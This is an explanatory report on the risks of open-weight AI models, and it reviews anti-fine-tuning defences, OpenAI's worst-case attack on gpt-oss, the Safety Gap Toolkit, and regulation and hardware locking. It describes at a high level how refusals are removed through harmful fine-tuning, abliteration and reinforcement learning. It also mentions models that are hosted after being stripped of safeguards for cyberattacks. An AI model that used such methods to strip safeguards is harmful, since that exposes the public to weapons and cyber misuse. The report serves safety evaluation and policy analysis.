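A claim of strong resistance needs a proof, so even the first row is not enough. A claim to prevent misuse in general also needs tests of attacks that don't use fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues found that such attacks raised the success rate against defended models, which had been below 10 percent in most cases, to between 16 and 96 percent.

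The recent defence PATCHER shows how the checklist can change how we interpret a result. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how PATCHER simulates long attacks and reuses each one for several defensive training steps to save computing power. The paper reports 67.5, 53.4 and 54.8 percent fewer successful attacks than with the next best method on three sets of harmful questions.

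All three figures come from attacks with BeaverTails data. The paper also reports attacks with two other datasets, and the variation between results, so readers can check the worst case. On the set of questions with the 67.5 percent reduction, the BeaverTails attack succeeded 18.2 percent of the time against PATCHER and 56.0 percent against the next best method. When the attack used Toxic-DPO, another dataset that an attacker is free to choose, the success rates were 71.4 and 76.1 percent, a reduction of only 6 percent.

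## What else can developers of open-weight models do?

Outside testers have found ways around most of the defences they examined, so a developer has to consider what happens if someone removes a model's safeguards. It can measure that risk before release, and it can delay releasing the weights, restrict them or withhold them entirely. After release, it depends largely on hosting sites, governments and chip makers to limit harm.

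### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers often test safety by counting how often the finished model refuses harmful requests. This is a poor guide for an open-weight model, because attackers can change the model. OpenAI therefore used its best training methods to attack gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

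Wallace and colleagues imitated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues' threat model has the same upper limit, but most tests of defences involve attackers with far less money. Wallace and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which Rosati and colleagues' threat model leaves out. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on hard science questions.

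For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions while it used a web browser, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. They combined public and internal datasets and added laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes, because the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes. The table compares the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

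| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |

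The model as released scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give any. After fine-tuning, it did better than human experts on that test but was still worse than them at finding mistakes in protocols. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open-weight models. OpenAI did not give those models the same training, so an attacker could have improved them too.

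For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. Other methods of improving it added no more than four percentage points.

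An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI's rules require extra caution with models that reach High capability, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was mostly no better than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to attackers, without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

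The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but had not done so for o4-mini. A model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset, so this doesn't contradict the better results O'Brien and colleagues got by filtering out nearly all documents on hazardous biology.

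### How long a worst-case test stays valid

This kind of test can only estimate what attackers could do with the tools and training methods available at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated even that, because their training sets were fairly small, their software for running the model was simple, and they did not train the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Later attackers may get more out of the same weights by using better datasets, more efficient training methods and software that divides a task among several copies of the model.

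Such a judgement can quickly go out of date, as cybersecurity shows. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex attacks from start to finish. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could do so. It produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 is a much newer model, so this doesn't mean that gpt-oss has become dangerous. But a developer who relied on the 2025 assessment of open-weight models' abilities would have been out of date within about a year.

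The objection is weaker for marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already download. Progress can make an old model more capable, but it can also make that model less important, because an attacker with the tools of 2026 would probably choose an open-weight model from 2026. The objection matters more if the model is far ahead of other open-weight models or unusually good at one dangerous subject.

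A developer can repeat the test every few months, but if the model fails after release, the developer can only warn people. It makes more sense to allow for better tools before release, by requiring the model to be well below the danger level instead of just below it.

Judging each release only by its marginal risk can let small increases add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 3 points higher than the best one already available. Each can say that its release adds little, but together they raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

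### The gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a cheaper test that other developers can run. Their software removes a model's refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration, then compares the model before and after. They estimate its effective dangerous capability as

$$\text{accuracy on WMDP}\times\text{compliance with dangerous requests}$$

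and call the difference between the two versions the safety gap.

They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. Most of the original models, whatever their size, complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests. After fine-tuning on only 51 harmful examples, or after abliteration, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent, while accuracy hardly changed.

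The gap grows because the formula multiplies compliance by accuracy. If compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent, the result rises from about 0.03 to 0.52 for a model with 55 percent accuracy, and from about 0.04 to 0.81 for one with 85 percent. A developer who tests only the guarded models would see almost no difference between them.

Fine-tuning lowered the quality ratings of the models' answers to harmless questions, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Abliteration caused almost no drop in the models on which the researchers could test it, which did not include the largest.

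The measure is rough. A model that guesses on WMDP and complies with every request scores 0.25, although it knows nothing useful. Compliance and accuracy are also measured on different questions, so a model may answer the harmless test questions well and still give poor answers to dangerous requests. The gap could be smaller for a model with filtered training data, since these models had only ordinary safety training. The results cover only two model families, but the pattern is plausible because a larger model usually knows more and so could do more harm if its refusals fail.

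Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at what leading open-weight developers had published about their own testing. Meta mentioned risk evaluations for Llama without giving methods or results, Alibaba reported a brief test of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek reported no testing. None of them appeared to have tested a model after removing its safeguards.

### Releasing a model in stages, or keeping it closed

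A developer can offer a new model through its own servers first, see how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights later. During the delay, software companies can fix flaws the model can find. A staged release can also begin with a small group, as when Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

That example also shows the limits of a developer acting alone. Fasano and colleagues, writing in September 2026, say Mythos Preview was announced five months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months over people with a comparable downloadable model, and Anthropic could not control when it ended.

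A developer that never publishes the weights can still withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access too, which shows why some users want open weights.

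A company can keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one, as OpenAI in effect did with o3 and gpt-oss. The public can study and adapt the weaker model, and attackers get less capability than the best model would have given them. For this to work, the published model must be much weaker in the subjects that matter for misuse, such as biology, not just in general ability.

### Licences and hosting sites

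A licence can forbid using a model for purposes such as fraud or weapons development. It gives the developer legal grounds to act against a company that openly breaks the terms, or to ask a hosting site to remove a modified copy. But a licence doesn't technically prevent misuse, and the developer usually can't see what people do with their copies. It mainly constrains businesses and universities with reputations to protect, and is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

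Hosting sites have more practical influence, because most people get modified models from a few of them. Hugging Face's rules, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces, prohibit content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access, and content that tries to generate malicious code. It is hard to tell whether these rules cover a model without refusals, because it will write malicious code if someone asks, but its maker may not have designed it for that.

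In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face enforced the rules unevenly. In early October, it had removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker openly advertised for cyberattacks. The same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, and other accounts also offered models they advertised for attacks. The makers of one of these models claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

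People who work on these models disagree about what the site should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing ready-made models to everyone goes much further. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replied that the result is simply a model that answers questions. Andrew Arditi, whose research abliteration is based on, said he felt torn.

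A stricter policy would make modified models harder to find. That would stop some people who lack the skill or patience to remove safeguards themselves, but it would not affect copies that people have already saved. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reports that users of another site, Civitai, organized an archive before its ban on models that imitate real people took effect, and uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Payment companies had pressed Civitai into the ban, so outside pressure can change a host's rules, but in this case it did not keep the models offline.

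### Who is responsible after someone modifies a model?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or company that places it on the market. It exempts providers of some open-source models from some of these duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that, for the exemption to apply, the licence must let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions, and the provider must not make money from it. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as making money, unless the provider uses the data only for security. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk don't qualify, so the developer of a very capable model can't avoid the stricter duties by publishing the weights.

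According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses computing power as a guide. According to its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used in the original training. For modifiers who can't find out or estimate that amount, Freshfields gives fallback limits of one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other models.

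This threshold is far too high to catch harmful fine-tuning. The 10,000-step attack priced earlier used about 0.015 percent as many tokens as Llama 2's original training, so an attacker would have to do more than 2,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach one-third. Abliteration requires no training. The threshold makes sense for its main purpose of sparing ordinary businesses that adapt a model from a provider's duties, but it also means someone can remove every safeguard from a model without becoming its provider. Criminal law still applies to what that person does with the model.

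Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider may still have duties when a modifier crosses the threshold. For most modified models, only the original provider has duties, so it has the strongest legal reason to consider before release what others could do with the weights.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission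 could recall a model in extreme cases, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* as the Act's most severe measure. A recall could end all access to a hosted model. It could also stop the provider of an open-weight model from distributing the file and might persuade hosting sites to remove it, but private copies would keep working.

### US rules and proposals on liability

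The United States has mostly not regulated published weights. A January 2025 Biden administration rule controlled exports of advanced chips and some closed model weights, but *The open weight paradox* notes that it excluded weights anyone could download. California's SB 53 counts later training toward the computing total that determines which models it covers, according to Huxiu's *EU issues first information requests to providers of general-purpose AI models* (2026), though the main disclosure duties begin only when a developer deploys a model. A small fine-tuning run adds almost nothing to the computing total.

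Several proposals from 2026 would go further. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models could matter a great deal for open weights, but only if officials used it before the weights were published.

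Other politicians want to make it easier to punish or sue those responsible for harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to make developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. A House Democrat's draft would help injured people sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law.

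Liability could give developers a reason to run tests like OpenAI's, since a court might ask whether the harm was foreseeable. But the company that trained the model, the stranger who removed its refusals, the website that distributed the modified version and the criminal who used it may all share the blame for an attack. If the developer had to pay for every misuse, few companies would publish capable weights. If it had to pay only when it failed to take reasonable care, its liability would depend largely on what courts consider reasonable when no known defence reliably stops harmful fine-tuning. Worst-case testing and filtering of training data seem like fair minimum requirements, because a developer can do both today.

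The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights instead. A safe harbour protects people from liability, usually if they meet certain conditions. It could encourage careful releases if developers had to test their models with the safeguards removed to qualify. Without that requirement, it would reduce the pressure on developers to look for problems.

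### Locking the weights to approved hardware

Anyone who can read a model's weights can change them, so some researchers want to let people run a model without reading its weights. The developer would publish only an encrypted file, and a user would need a chip with a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip would first send the developer, or a service acting for it, a message identifying the software it was running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation. If the software was an approved version, the developer or service would send back a key that unlocked the weights inside the protected area.

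Approved software could answer prompts but prevent users from training or editing the model. It could also allow fine-tuning with restrictions, for example by checking the training data first. The model would run on the user's own machine, so private documents could stay there. This approach would block fine-tuning and abliteration by an attacker without access to the weights, although jailbreak prompts could still work.

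The protection would depend on every approved chip resisting attack. An attacker who owns one can take it apart, measure its electrical signals and try again for months, with nobody watching. If one attack succeeded, the attacker could publish the unlocked weights, and everyone else's lock would be useless. The approach is more promising if the chips are in guarded data centres, but then the model is not very different from one the developer hosts.

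Developers could also protect the weights with a secret key alone, scrambling them so that the model gives no useful answers until an authorized user supplies the key. This would stop someone who downloaded the file without permission from using the model, but it would not stop an authorized user from fine-tuning the unscrambled model or sharing the key. Computing with weights that stay encrypted throughout would avoid this problem, but the methods for doing so are far too slow for a large language model.

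Another proposal is to build the restriction into chips, which might block large unlicensed training jobs, whatever the model. This is poorly suited to preventing harmful fine-tuning, because an attack on a small model takes one processor a few hours and looks like any other small job. It might work better for a model with a trillion weights, which needs dozens of connected processors. Even then, older chips without the restriction would remain in use for years.

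A model locked in any of these ways is no longer an open-weight model in the usual sense, because people can't freely change it. The table shows what users would keep and lose if the weights were locked to approved hardware.

| | Open weights | Locked to approved hardware | Hosted by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it without sending data to the developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study the weights | Yes | No | No |
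| Fine-tune it | Freely | Only as the developer allows | Only as the developer allows |
| Keep using it if the developer objects | Yes | Only if the chip needs no renewed permission | No |

Calling a locked model open would be misleading, but locking could be a reasonable way to offer a model that the developer would otherwise keep on its own servers.

### The case for open weights and the case for limits

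The strongest political argument for open weights is that they spread power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says in the Newsroom America article that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. A company that controls the only good models can raise prices, refuse customers or shape what people can ask. An essay in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They can adapt an open model to their own language and laws.

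Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a commercial model refused to help, SiliconANGLE reported in *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Safeguards that block attackers can also block people responding to an attack, because both need to discuss how the attack works.

US companies can also argue that if they stop publishing weights, people will use Chinese models instead, and the world won't necessarily be safer. The essay in Just Security makes this point, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would promote American open models for a similar reason. The argument is weaker for a model that would give attackers something new than for one no more capable than those already available.

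The case for limiting releases starts with their permanence. Because a developer can't correct an error after release, it is reasonable to demand better evidence beforehand, especially for models that could contribute to many deaths.

Evidence of serious harm is still limited. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether one was involved.

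Most of the companies in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run open models, organized an industry letter defending those models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign but said it opposed a ban. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

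There are many options between banning open-weight models and having no rules for them. *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models*, published in Tech Policy Press, opposes a ban but argues that open-weight developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. An essay in Just Security recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks, and expects export controls on open models to be porous. For most models, a worst-case test would probably support publication, because similar abilities are already available. The decision is harder for the few models that would clearly give attackers something new. A developer can offer hosted access to those models first and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare.
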